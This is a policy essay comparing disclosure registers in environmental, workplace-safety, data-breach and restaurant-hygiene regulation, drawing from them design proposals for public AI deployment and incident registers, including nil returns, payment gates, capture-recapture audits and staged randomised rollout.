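Databases of AI incidents compiled from press reports can't show how common incidents are. They include an incident only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will easily make it into the database, but a triage tool that adds three hours to an old man's wait probably won't. The number of entries may double because there were more incidents or because more journalists were looking for them. Counting is difficult too, because editors have to decide whether one fault in 30 hospitals is one incident or 30. Press reports also seldom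 include the software version or the logs that an investigator would need to find the cause.

A regulator could use a press-based database to estimate how many incidents companies fail to report. Suppose the regulator has received 20 reports, and the press has covered 10 incidents that met the legal definition. If 4 of those 10 are among the 20 reports, companies reported 40 per cent of the incidents that the press found. If they reported incidents that the press missed at the same rate, the true total would be 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50.

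The real number would probably be higher, because a company is more likely to report an incident that is already in the news. Whatever the total, the regulator could ask each company responsible for the six missing reports why it had not filed. Only officials can make this comparison while the reports are secret. If California published the date and developer of each incident, anyone with access to a newspaper archive could make it too.

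## What the registers that changed behaviour had in common

Five questions help compare the registers described so far. Does anyone measure the harm independently of the register? Can readers compare one entry with another? Does somebody with power over the organisation act on the entries? Does an organisation lose anything by staying off the register? Has anyone measured a change in behaviour? The EU's AI database and the AI incident laws are too new to include.

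| Register | Independent measure of harm | Comparable entries | User with power | Cost of absence | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases (US) | Partly, by air monitors | Poorly; a pound of arsenic counts the same as a pound of acetone | State regulators | None below the threshold | Partly; no comparison group for the register itself |
| Power plants' carbon (US) | Yes | Yes | Probably shareholders or the public | Large daily fine | Emission rates down 7%, but up at unregistered plants |
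| Listed companies' carbon (Britain) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Omissions easy to spot | Emissions down 8%, but estimated supply-chain emissions up 4.3% |
| Lobbying (US) | No | Partly | Rarely | Almost none | None |
| Lobbying (EU) | No | Partly | Officials who refuse meetings | Loss of some meetings | Only in the number of registrations |
| Algorithm register (Netherlands) | No | No | MPs, mostly about missing entries | Embarrassment | None |
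| Algorithm records (Britain) | No | No | MPs, mostly about missing records | Very little | None |
| Federal AI inventory (US) | No | Poorly | White House budget office, on paper | Very little | Four systems retired at one department, cause unknown |
| Hiring audits (New York City) | No | Poorly, because of missing data | Rarely | A fine, seldom enforced | One employer's own account |
| Generative AI filings (China) | Partly, in the regulator's review | Not by the public | The regulator | No access to the market | One developer's account |
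| Automated-vehicle crashes (US) | Often, by police | Not without mileage | Safety and licensing agencies | Large fines, and lost permits in one case | Recalls, but no comparison group |

Researchers have measured a clear fall in harm only under the two carbon rules, the only ones with a full independent measure of the harm. This pattern is partly circular, because nobody could have detected an improvement without such a measure, so the lack of measured change under the AI registers is not evidence that they failed. Eleven cases are too few to show which conditions matter. Disclosure rules in some other fields allow better tests because researchers there had both outside data and a comparison group.

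### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades appear to meet every condition, since outside inspectors do the scoring and diners can see when a card is missing from the window. Inspectors had already been scoring restaurants for years when the county introduced the cards in January 1998, so Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, could compare the periods before and after. They combined the scores with sales tax records and hospital admissions. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5 per cent more revenue than a B, scores rose by about 5 per cent, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. Fung and colleagues base their example of a successful disclosure cycle on these results.

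Later research did not support the finding that the grades reduced illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. It found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, and that admissions were still falling from that peak when grading began. Between 1995 and 1999, admissions fell by about 17 per cent both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. The paper also applied the original method to those other counties and found an apparent grading effect of the same size.

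In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the decline is insignificant when they compare Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved restaurants across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that the region covers 55,000 square miles. Inspectors visited each restaurant only once or twice a year, so any benefit should have built up gradually, starting in Los Angeles. But the apparent effect appeared across the whole region within three months. The outbreak seems to have come mainly from one large egg ranch, which is a much better explanation.

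Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a cleaner kitchen. For some violations, inspectors deduct either 2 or 4 points, depending on how severe they think the violation is. If a restaurant has 92 points left when the inspector finds another such violation, deducting 2 leaves it with 90 and an A, while deducting 4 gives it a B. *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (Makofske, 2020) studied inspections from 2014 to 2016 and found that restaurants on the edge of a higher grade were 28 to 40 per cent more likely to get the smaller deduction. In 2017 the county added a penalty for repeated serious violations. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) found that inspectors then became 46 per cent more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the new penalty put a grade at risk.

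If an outside inspector's score is also what gets published, businesses have a reason to seek her leniency, so the score is not an independent measure of harm. Staying independent is even harder for auditors of hiring software in New York, because the employer may also be paying them.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

The US mine safety agency has published inspections, violations and injuries for every mine on its website since 2000, but few people looked at them. In 2010, after an accident in West Virginia killed 29 miners, Congress made companies registered with the financial regulator repeat their serious safety citations in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines belonging to these companies with about 23,500 others. Citations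 per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent at the companies' mines, relative to the others.

Minor citations did not increase here, as they would have if inspectors had become more lenient by recording serious violations as minor ones, which companies did not have to disclose again. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. This is good evidence that the companies changed how they worked, because a change in paperwork would not have slowed production.

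The companies that had to disclose might also have reacted more strongly than others to the accident itself. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to all mines. The two groups responded to that law in the same way.

Investors probably contributed to the improvement. Companies must announce an imminent-danger order at a mine within four business days, and their shares fell by an average of 0.41 per cent when they did so. Mutual funds also sold shares, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Different companies make these announcements on different days, so this evidence largely avoids the problem that Bui found in the studies of toxic releases.

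The agency's website often listed a mine under the name of a subsidiary, so it took some work to find out how safe a whole company was. The financial reports combined the safety records of each parent company's mines, and senior managers had to certify the result. As with British carbon reporting, this changed who saw the information and who had to sign it.

### One press release or 210 inspections

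In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines about employers whose fines reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened after fines just above and just below the cutoff. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so the main difference between them is the publicity.

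The American Economic Association's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) reports that, after an OSHA press release about one employer, others in the same industry within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Injuries also fell. Slides from a 2022 presentation of the paper show effects up to 50 kilometres away, with larger ones in areas with strong local newspapers.

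Employers improved their compliance only where unions were strong. Johnson concludes that they acted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. This is the best evidence that it matters whether the people who use a disclosure have power, because the same kind of press release had different effects depending on union strength. It also fits Fung and colleagues' finding that labels on hazardous substances did little for workers who had no power to change their conditions.

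OSHA wrote the press releases from its own inspections, so an employer could not leave anything out. It publicised only the worst cases, and a newspaper editor can use a paragraph about one dangerous factory nearby much more easily than a spreadsheet of 1,300 algorithms.

### Letters about stolen data

American data breach laws require an organisation that loses people's personal data to tell them. By the end of 2009, 45 states had passed one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) measures the laws' effect using identity theft complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, which firms can't reduce by keeping quiet. Counts of reported breaches would not have worked, because many breaches become known only once a law requires firms to report them. Comparing states before and after they passed a law,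 the paper estimates that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 5.7 per cent. The published version puts the figure at 6.1 per cent.

This doesn't establish that firms improved their security. People who get a letter can cancel their cards or block new credit in their name, and that alone could produce the whole reduction.

A single average also hides differences between the laws. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state that adopted a given provision with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend. The basic duty to notify people reduced reports of identity theft by only about 3 to 5 per cent, while a duty to tell the state regulator reduced them by about 10 per cent. Requiring firms to send letters even about breaches they considered low-risk raised reports by about 5 per cent. People may stop reading such letters when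 they get too many, or the letters may prompt more victims to report a theft.

These results are less certain than those on mines or workplace safety. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes whether breach laws work as "far from settled". Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, suggests that firms may be buying insurance against the cost of breaches instead of preventing them. The larger effect of notifying a regulator still fits the other cases, because a regulator can investigate a firm and a customer who receives a notification letter usually can't.

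### Does disclosure give cover?

In an experiment published in 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosure could make people behave worse. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't have to. The guessers made some allowance for the bias but not enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

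The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to push harder, or they may have exaggerated to offset the scepticism they expected. A company could reason similarly about a register entry that says its software "may contain errors". But the experiment was a game between strangers, with no penalty for bad advice, and the advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. When Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn the conflict down, in experiments published in 2014, a duty to disclose led more of them to do so. Disclosure may therefore do most good where an organisation can still choose another system, and be most likely to backfire where a long contract already commits it to one.

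In 2016 China's stock market regulator made all listed companies disclose what they gave to President Xi Jinping's campaign against poverty. Those on a list drawn up in 2008 also had to include this in a separate report on their social and environmental record, where it was much more prominent. In *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure*, Jiang, Kang and Liang (2024) used difference-in-differences to compare these companies with the rest from 2013 to 2019.

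The companies with the extra report increased their donations by about $500,000 more than the others did. They also released 5,258 more tons of pollutants relative to the others. Jiang and colleagues estimate that preventing this pollution would have cost between $0.68 million and $2.05 million, more than the extra donations. The increase in pollution was concentrated in companies short of money, and business growth did not explain it. Companies with the extra report also received more government subsidies and more loans from state-owned banks.

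The companies did change the conduct they had to highlight, so this is not quite cover. But they seem to have done it by neglecting something less visible, and the state rewarded them. An AI register could have the same effect if it required vendors to report bias between men and women but not how often a system is wrong. A vendor might then equalise the error rates by making the system less accurate for men.

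There is still no direct evidence on whether a register entry protects an organisation from blame. A simple experiment would be to show people a news story about a benefits agency whose software wrongly accused a claimant, tell half of them that the agency had listed the software in a public register, and see whether that half blamed the agency less.

### Where the pattern breaks

The restaurant grades are the clearest exception. They met all the conditions in the table, but there is little credible evidence that they made anyone healthier. Easy comparison can even do harm, because a single letter gives inspectors and restaurants an exact cutoff to aim for.

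Some registers also do not need a penalty for absence. Mining companies gained nothing by hiding a citation that was already on a government website, and OSHA did not need employers to report their own fines. A penalty is needed only when the organisation controls the information, as lobbyists and most users of AI do. An independent record of the harm can therefore largely replace fines and gates.

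The register user with power over an organisation can be an official rather than a member of the public. In China, a regulator can refuse developers permission, and Cruise lost its permits after two agencies compared what they knew. Publicity matters more when officials have no such power or don't use it.

None of the conditions prevents displacement. Power companies still ran their small plants dirtier despite large fines and good independent data. The Chinese companies shifted the damage from a subject they had to highlight to one they didn't.

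With those corrections, in the power plant, mine and workplace cases alike, someone other than the organisation already held data on the harm, and a new rule put that data in front of people who could penalise the organisation for the harm. Most AI registers are meant to get the organisation itself to produce the data, which is harder.

### From factories to AI

An engineer can measure a plant's carbon dioxide emissions, and a ton is the same whichever plant emits it. Wrongly refused benefit claims are harder to count because somebody has to know which claims should have succeeded, which may mean reopening the files. Some AI harms are easier to observe than others, and crashes come closest to mine injuries in this respect. Wrong face matches are harder to count because an officer may never learn that the match was wrong. Wrong hiring decisions are harder still, since nobody finds out how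 well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

AI systems also change much faster than factories or mines. A mine that inspectors visit four times a year is mostly the same each time. If a provider updates its software every two weeks, an annual register entry covers 26 versions, and an error rate measured in January may be a poor guide to the version in use in December. Frequent updates also make it harder for researchers to tell whether disclosure reduced errors, because a fall could come from an update that the provider had planned anyway.

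A third difference is that hundreds of organisations may use the same model, which makes the effects of a register hard to measure. Suppose 300 hospitals use the same triage tool, and only the 150 in one state have to disclose its errors. If the provider responds by improving the tool everywhere, errors fall equally in both groups, and a difference-in-differences analysis shows no effect even though the register worked. Because the hospitals share a tool, their error rates are also not independent, so the sample is closer to one observation than to 300.

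Sharing a model also weakens the pressure on each organisation that uses it. A factory owner named in the local newspaper can't easily blame anyone else, but a hospital can blame its supplier, and the supplier can blame how the hospital used the tool. Public bodies also have no investors like those who seem to have influenced mining companies. The findings on unions may carry over better, because nurses who use a triage tool every day can refuse to rely on it, whereas rejected job applicants don't know one another.

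An inspector can give the same 1,000 test cases to every hiring tool on the market, compare the results, and repeat the test after each update. She can't run the same day's production through every chemical plant in the country, so in this respect AI is easier to check than a factory. The test would not show how recruiters use the scores, but it would measure the software without relying on what the employer or the vendor chose to write in a register.

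## How to design deployment and incident registers for AI

Researchers know more about how to use disclosed data than about how to get organisations to disclose it. Several studies found less harm after a government showed independent data to people with power, but nobody has compared a register that requires nil returns with one that doesn't. The table separates design choices based on measured effects from those based on inference. Nobody has tested any of them on an AI register, so applying even the best-supported ones means assuming that AI deployers would react as mines and factories did.

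| Design choice | Finding behind it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show independent data on harm to people who can act on them | Injuries fell 13% after mining companies had to repeat safety citations in financial reports | Measured |
| Publicise the worst cases locally | One workplace safety press release did as much as 210 inspections | Measured |
| Report to a regulator as well as to the people affected | Telling regulators about data breaches reduced identity theft more than telling customers | Measured, less certain |
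| Publish analysis as well as raw entries | Health risks fell in states that analysed their toxic release data | Measured association |
| Report for the whole organisation | Power companies' emission rates rose at plants outside the register | Displacement measured, remedy inferred |
| Withhold contracts or payments from the unregistered | Registrations rose after more EU officials could meet only registered lobbyists | Suggestive, and only about registering |
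| Require nil returns and registered exemptions | Researchers in New York couldn't tell exempt employers from violators | Inference |
| Collect exposure data | Crash counts without mileage make the biggest fleet look the most dangerous | Inference |
| Keep old versions and retired systems visible | Homeland Security changed and deleted entries without explanation | Inference |
| Start audits outside the register | Auditors of American lobbying never look for unregistered lobbyists | Inference |

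### Start from the decision

According to Guha and colleagues, US Customs and Border Protection once refused to classify its facial scanning as AI and left it out of its inventory. The EU's definition of AI leaves room for similar arguments. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) note in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that the European Commission's guidelines count expert systems as AI but not linear or logistic regression. A logistic regression turns weighted facts about a person into a probability, and a welfare office could use one to choose whom to investigate.

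A deployment register should start from a list of decisions, such as hiring, lending, housing, medical priority, benefits and policing. Software that scores, ranks, flags or recommends people for one of these decisions would be in scope whatever its technique, even if a person makes the final decision. Sorting a spreadsheet would count only if the order determined, for example, whose claim an investigator opened first. The definition shouldn't depend on how much weight the output carries, because employers in New York can escape the law there by giving the output less weight.

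If small users need an exemption, the reporting threshold should be based on the total number of people affected across the organisation, including its subsidiaries and contractors. For example, if four contractors each handle 900 people's cases a year for an agency, none of them reaches a threshold of 1,000, but the agency's total is 3,600. An organisation that falls below the threshold should also keep reporting for two more years. Otherwise a drop from 1,050 people to 990 would look as if the organisation had stopped using the system, a problem that toxic chemical registers already have.

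Providers would describe each system once. Deployers would add a short entry for each use, citing the number of the provider's entry. If 300 hospitals used one triage tool, the register would contain one description and 300 short entries. A patient could look up her hospital, and a regulator could find every hospital that uses the tool.

Every public body, and every private organisation above a certain size, should file a return each year, even if it has nothing to register. Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reports the Dutch data protection authority's finding that more than half of municipalities, and more than three quarters of independent administrative bodies, had registered no algorithms. Some may have had none to register. If every body without entries had to sign a statement that it had no algorithms to register, those that did have some would have to register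 them or make a false statement.

Some evidence suggests that a voluntary register can miss most systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 70 organisations that reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used. Only 5 per cent of the systems were in the national register. Excluding the 167 that were still experimental, coverage would have been below a tenth. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Anyone who claims an exemption should therefore have to register the claim and publish the reason. The EU will require registration of the claim but will no longer require publication of the reason.

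### No number, no payment

A city's finance office could reject any invoice for covered software that lacks a register number. Britain's approach is weaker because it releases money in exchange for a promise to publish a record, and nothing happens if the department forgets. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check like the city's for the most advanced models, which other companies could use only after confirming that the developer had registered them. Private employers don't need the city's money, but a similar rule could work for them if vendors of hiring software had to obtain a customer's register number before activating its account.

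Organisations should receive a registration number for filing an entry, whatever the entry contains, so that requiring the number doesn't penalise openness the way President Obama's rules on lobbyists did.

A payment gate can't catch software that a department's own analysts wrote, because nobody sends an invoice for it.

### What each entry should contain

For a system that selects people, the most useful figures are how many it assessed, how many it selected and how many of those selections were wrong. Guha and colleagues argue that someone deciding whether to buy a system or follow its advice learns more from its performance than from a description of its training data. The law should require deployers to measure errors, because a duty to publish only what they already know would give them a reason not to look for errors.

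An incident register needs exposure data too, as well as the size of each incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. An incident report should therefore state how many people the event affected, and the linked deployment entry should state how many people used the system.

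Linking a deployment register to an incident register requires an identifier that stays the same when a system's name, supplier or department changes. Guha and colleagues point out that without registration, regulators may struggle to tell which system a report concerns or whether anyone still uses it. Letters about a decision should also include the identifier so that people can quote it in a complaint.

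Each entry also needs a history of its changes. Peljto and colleagues describe a proposal by Lorenz for a German register with "bitemporal" records, which store both when something changed and when the register's staff entered the change. Suppose a city lowers a fraud tool's cutoff on 3 March but reports it on 20 May. The register would show both dates, so anyone could see that the public entry was wrong for eleven weeks. It would also keep deleted text and retired systems visible.

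People disagree about whether registers should include systems that aren't yet in use. Lorenz would leave them out, partly because many entries on an existing German platform described systems that weren't operating. Others would include them so that people can object early. Amsterdam's early consultation on its welfare model supports including them. A clear label such as "planned" should deal with most of Lorenz's concern.

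*Making Algorithm Registers Work for Meaningful Transparency* (Pénicaud, 2025), which surveyed 34 registers in the EU, recommended that organisations justify missing information. "Not measured, because the system started last week" is a reasonable justification, but an organisation that still gave it two years later would give an inspector a reason to investigate.

### Finding the systems nobody registered

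Auditors should draw part of their sample from procurement records, complaints and replies to information requests. Procurement records reveal software the organisation bought, and complaints can reveal software it wrote itself. The replies may mention systems that staff forgot to register.

The overlap between two lists also gives an estimate of how many systems both have missed, just as press reports can help to estimate unreported incidents. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. If *n*₁ is the number of systems in the register, *n*₂ the number that auditors find independently and *m* the number on both lists, the estimated total is

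*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose a city has registered 120 systems. Auditors find 80 without using the register, and 48 of these are in it. The estimated total is 120 × 80 ÷ 48 = 200 systems, so the register covers 120 ÷ 200 = 60 per cent of them. Chance alone could put the total between about 172 and 228. If the city only merged the two lists, it would count 152 systems and put coverage at 79 per cent.

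*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) tested the method on deaths at work in Norway, which employers must report to the labour inspectorate. From 2000 to 2003 the inspectorate registered 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both lists. The method therefore gives an estimate of 171 × 141 ÷ 98 = 246 deaths. Combining four registers also gave 246. The exact match was partly luck, since pairing the inspectorate's register with compensation records gave 265. On either estimate, the inspectorate missed roughly a third of the deaths, even though the legal duty to report was clear and deaths are very hard to hide.

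The estimate is too low when both lists contain the same conspicuous cases. According to *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make a register look more complete than it is. Conspicuous systems such as chatbots and cameras could have the same effect on a city's AI register.

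Suppose the city really has 300 systems, of which 100 are conspicuous and 200 are obscure. The register lists 120 systems, including 90 conspicuous ones and 30 obscure ones. Auditors find 80 systems, including 48 conspicuous ones and 32 obscure ones. About 43 of the conspicuous systems they find and 5 of the obscure ones will be in the register, so the overlap is 48. All three inputs are the same as before and the formula still gives 200, but true coverage is 40 per cent.

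Auditors can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each kind of system, which in this example gives a total of about 292. They can also use more lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, because researchers need a third list to test whether the other two depend on each other.

### Who has to respond

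The law should name a body that must answer serious entries by a deadline. For example, the body might have 30 days to respond to a report that benefits were wrongly stopped, by ordering a correction, opening an investigation or explaining why neither is necessary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets criteria for judging national incident reporting, including whether officials have published records of how they handled particular incidents and whether they responded to incidents that outsiders had recorded in public databases. Evidence that officials use a reporting channel is a better test than the channel's existence, because a government can set one up in a week.

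This body should send short press releases about the worst cases to local newspapers and staff unions, because the workplace safety releases worked where unions were strong. It should also open its files to information requests, since companies' toxic emissions fell in states that strengthened the right to make them.

Serious incidents need quick individual reports, while quarterly totals are enough for near misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. It also recommends that governments support independent incident databases, which officials could use to check companies' reports. Members of the public should be able to report too, because a deployer may not notice the harm or may prefer not to report it.

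The fine for omission should follow from the omission formula. Listing is cheaper than omission when

*F* > (*C* − *G*) ÷ *p*

A company might lose $300,000 if it registers a system and the entry looks bad, but lose a $100,000 contract if it has no registration number. If auditors find one in four unregistered systems, the fine for not registering must exceed ($300,000 − $100,000) ÷ 0.25 = $800,000 to make registering the cheaper choice. If they find one in fifty, the fine must exceed $10 million. Better audits are probably more realistic than fines of that size.

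Officials also have to be willing to impose the fines. Guha and colleagues cite a study of American clinical trials in which almost 55 per cent of the sample broke federal reporting rules. Late reports could cost sponsors thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing them. Small late fees should therefore apply automatically. Fining a city's welfare office mostly takes money from residents, so suspending its AI system until the office registers it would probably work better.

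Registration should give no legal protection. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) treats it as misbranding when a medical device company uses its US registration number to suggest official approval. An equivalent rule for AI would prohibit a vendor from advertising its hiring tool as "registered with the government". A court could still find a registered system unlawful, and an entry in the register would not excuse a deployer that knew about a fault and did not fix it.

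The public part of the register would show residents each system's purpose, supplier, responsible official, outcome figures and incident summaries. A confidential part, open to regulators, would hold the risk indicators, logs and detailed test results. Each confidential item would need a reason for its secrecy and a date when that secrecy ends.

### Introducing the register in stages

If a disclosure duty starts everywhere on the same day, as it did for toxic releases and automated vehicles, researchers have no comparison group. A government could instead choose at random which systems enter the public register first. It should randomise by product rather than by deployer, because a provider that fixes a tool for one city will usually fix it for all of them.

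Suppose outside reviewers measure how often 60 tools make wrong selections, and 30 of the tools then enter the register. Over the next year, the rate falls from 15 to 11 per cent among the registered tools and from 15 to 14 per cent among the rest. The estimated effect of registration is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points. The true effect is larger if providers in the second group improve their tools early, as they may because they know they will have to register later.

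Delaying registration leaves some people unprotected for a year, but few governments have enough staff to register everything at once. Some delay is therefore likely anyway, and choosing the order by lot costs almost nothing.

### A benefits tool from purchase to incident

Suppose a city wants to buy software that flags benefit claims for investigation. Before signing the contract, it lists the tool in the register as "planned", with the vendor's number, the proposed use and the name of the responsible official. Claimants' groups object that the software may wrongly flag people with irregular wages, so the city agrees to measure errors for them separately. The contract requires the vendor to provide notes on each update, and the finance office pays only once the register entry is complete.

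The tool goes live in January. Every quarter, outside reviewers reassess 100 randomly chosen flagged claims without seeing the tool's score. On 1 April the vendor installs version 2.3.

| Period | Version | Claims screened | Flagged | Estimated wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 2.2 | 5,000 | 250 | 40 (16%) |
| April to June | 2.3 | 5,000 | 260 | 91 (35%) |

The number of flags hardly changes, so a register without error rates would show nothing unusual. In May, the city stops payments to a care worker whose shifts vary from week to week, and she falls behind with her rent. The city's letter includes the tool's register number, and she quotes it in her complaint. The city confirms the mistake and files an incident report that includes the tool's number and version.

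The regulator finds that eleven other cities use version 2.3 and warns them the same day. It orders the city to go back to version 2.2 and to review every claim flagged since 1 April. The entry for version 2.3 stays in the register, marked as withdrawn, with a link to the incident and the regulator's answer.

If the city had built the tool itself and never registered it, the payment gate would have made no difference. An auditor who sampled complaints might still have found the care worker's letter and asked why her payments had stopped, but only if she had complained, and many people in her position don't. The reviewers' random sample includes people who don't complain, but only once the tool is registered.

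### Objections

Small organisations would find these duties harder than large ones. Guha and colleagues note that small federal agencies struggled with the American inventory, and that securities law already requires less of smaller companies. A small deployer could quote the provider's description and add only its own figures. Most would have few entries, since 88 per cent of the organisations in the Dutch audit used no more than three AI systems. Measuring errors would take the most work. Reviewing 100 files at 30 minutes each takes 50 hours, which is a lot for a housing charity with six staff. Regulators could review a joint sample from all the small users of one tool, but this would still cost money. That cost is a good reason to start with decisions that can deprive someone of their income, home or liberty.

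Trade secrecy is a weaker objection. A rival learns little about how a tool works from knowing that 16 per cent of its flags were wrong. Vendors have a better case for hiding their customer lists, which competitors could use to win clients, but a rejected applicant needs to know whose software assessed her. The law should also list the facts that a company can never withhold. Tesla withheld the narratives of its first robotaxi crashes, and without such a rule companies are likely to ask for secrecy where disclosure would embarrass them.

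Security can justify withholding particular details for a time, such as risk indicators or an unfixed flaw, but it seldom justifies hiding that a system exists or how often it is wrong. Police surveillance is the hardest case, because suspects may change their behaviour just from knowing that a tool exists. Even there, the police could publish yearly totals for each type of tool and give the remaining details to a judge or an independent inspector.

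Any published figure gives deployers a reason to improve the figure instead of the system. Suppose a city counts a flag as wrong only if the claimant wins an appeal. If 150 of 1,000 flags are wrong but only 30 people appeal and win, the city reports an error rate of 3 per cent instead of 15, and it can lower the rate further by making appeals harder. Having outside reviewers check a random sample of flags prevents this. Guha and colleagues also suggest that developers register their tests and measures in advance, as researchers do in clinical trials, so that they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. A single overall grade would be a mistake, given how Los Angeles inspectors treated restaurants near a cutoff.

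If each AI agent counted as a separate system, the number of entries could become unmanageable. A landlord might use 10,000 short-lived agents in a year to read applications, check references and rank tenants. If the register requires one entry for each type of decision, the landlord needs only an entry for tenant selection, with the error rate and the number of applicants, which the software can count. Deployers should be able to install an urgent fix before recording it, provided they record it within a few days, because requiring paperwork before every update would leave known faults in place for longer.

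It is harder to deal with agents that take on new work without anyone deciding they should. An assistant set up to summarise job applications may begin to recommend whom to reject. If the manager who set it up doesn't notice, the organisation could honestly but wrongly report that it has nothing to register. The same problem arises without agents when a caseworker pastes a claim into a general-purpose chatbot and asks what to do. Deployers could search their logs for such uses, but nobody knows how many they would find.

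### How other proposals differ

McKernon and colleagues would register only the most advanced models, before their release, and keep the entries confidential. Developers would confirm or update them twice a year and face fines set as a percentage of turnover. Such a register would help a government understand what companies are building, but a benefit claimant couldn't use it to find out that her city uses one of the models. It would also leave out simple scoring tools, which can do serious harm with very little computing power. Model and deployment registers could share identifiers, so that officials could trace a deployment entry to the underlying model.

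Lorenz's German register is much closer to the design described here. It has 30 fields, including the results of risk assessments, and lets any user send feedback. It would document reviews of a system's legality and ethics, but its staff would not conduct them. This keeps the staff out of disputes they may not be equipped to settle. It also makes it more important that someone else checks the entries.

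For incidents, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public, all using the same basic data fields. It also proposes an independent board to investigate the causes of significant incidents. Such a board is useful because the regulator may have contributed to an incident by approving or ignoring the system. The board would work better with a deployment register, which investigators could use to find out who else uses the same version.

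Tsipursky (2026), in *Central Europe's AI Rollout Needs a Public Error Register*, objects that the EU's new labels for AI-generated content don't tell citizens whether a system misunderstood them or relied on outdated information. Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, wants AI companies to publish their safety policies and the works they train on, and to report each year on government demands for users' data. Those disclosures would help people judge the companies that build AI, but a tenant whose landlord's software rejected her would still need a register of who uses that software.
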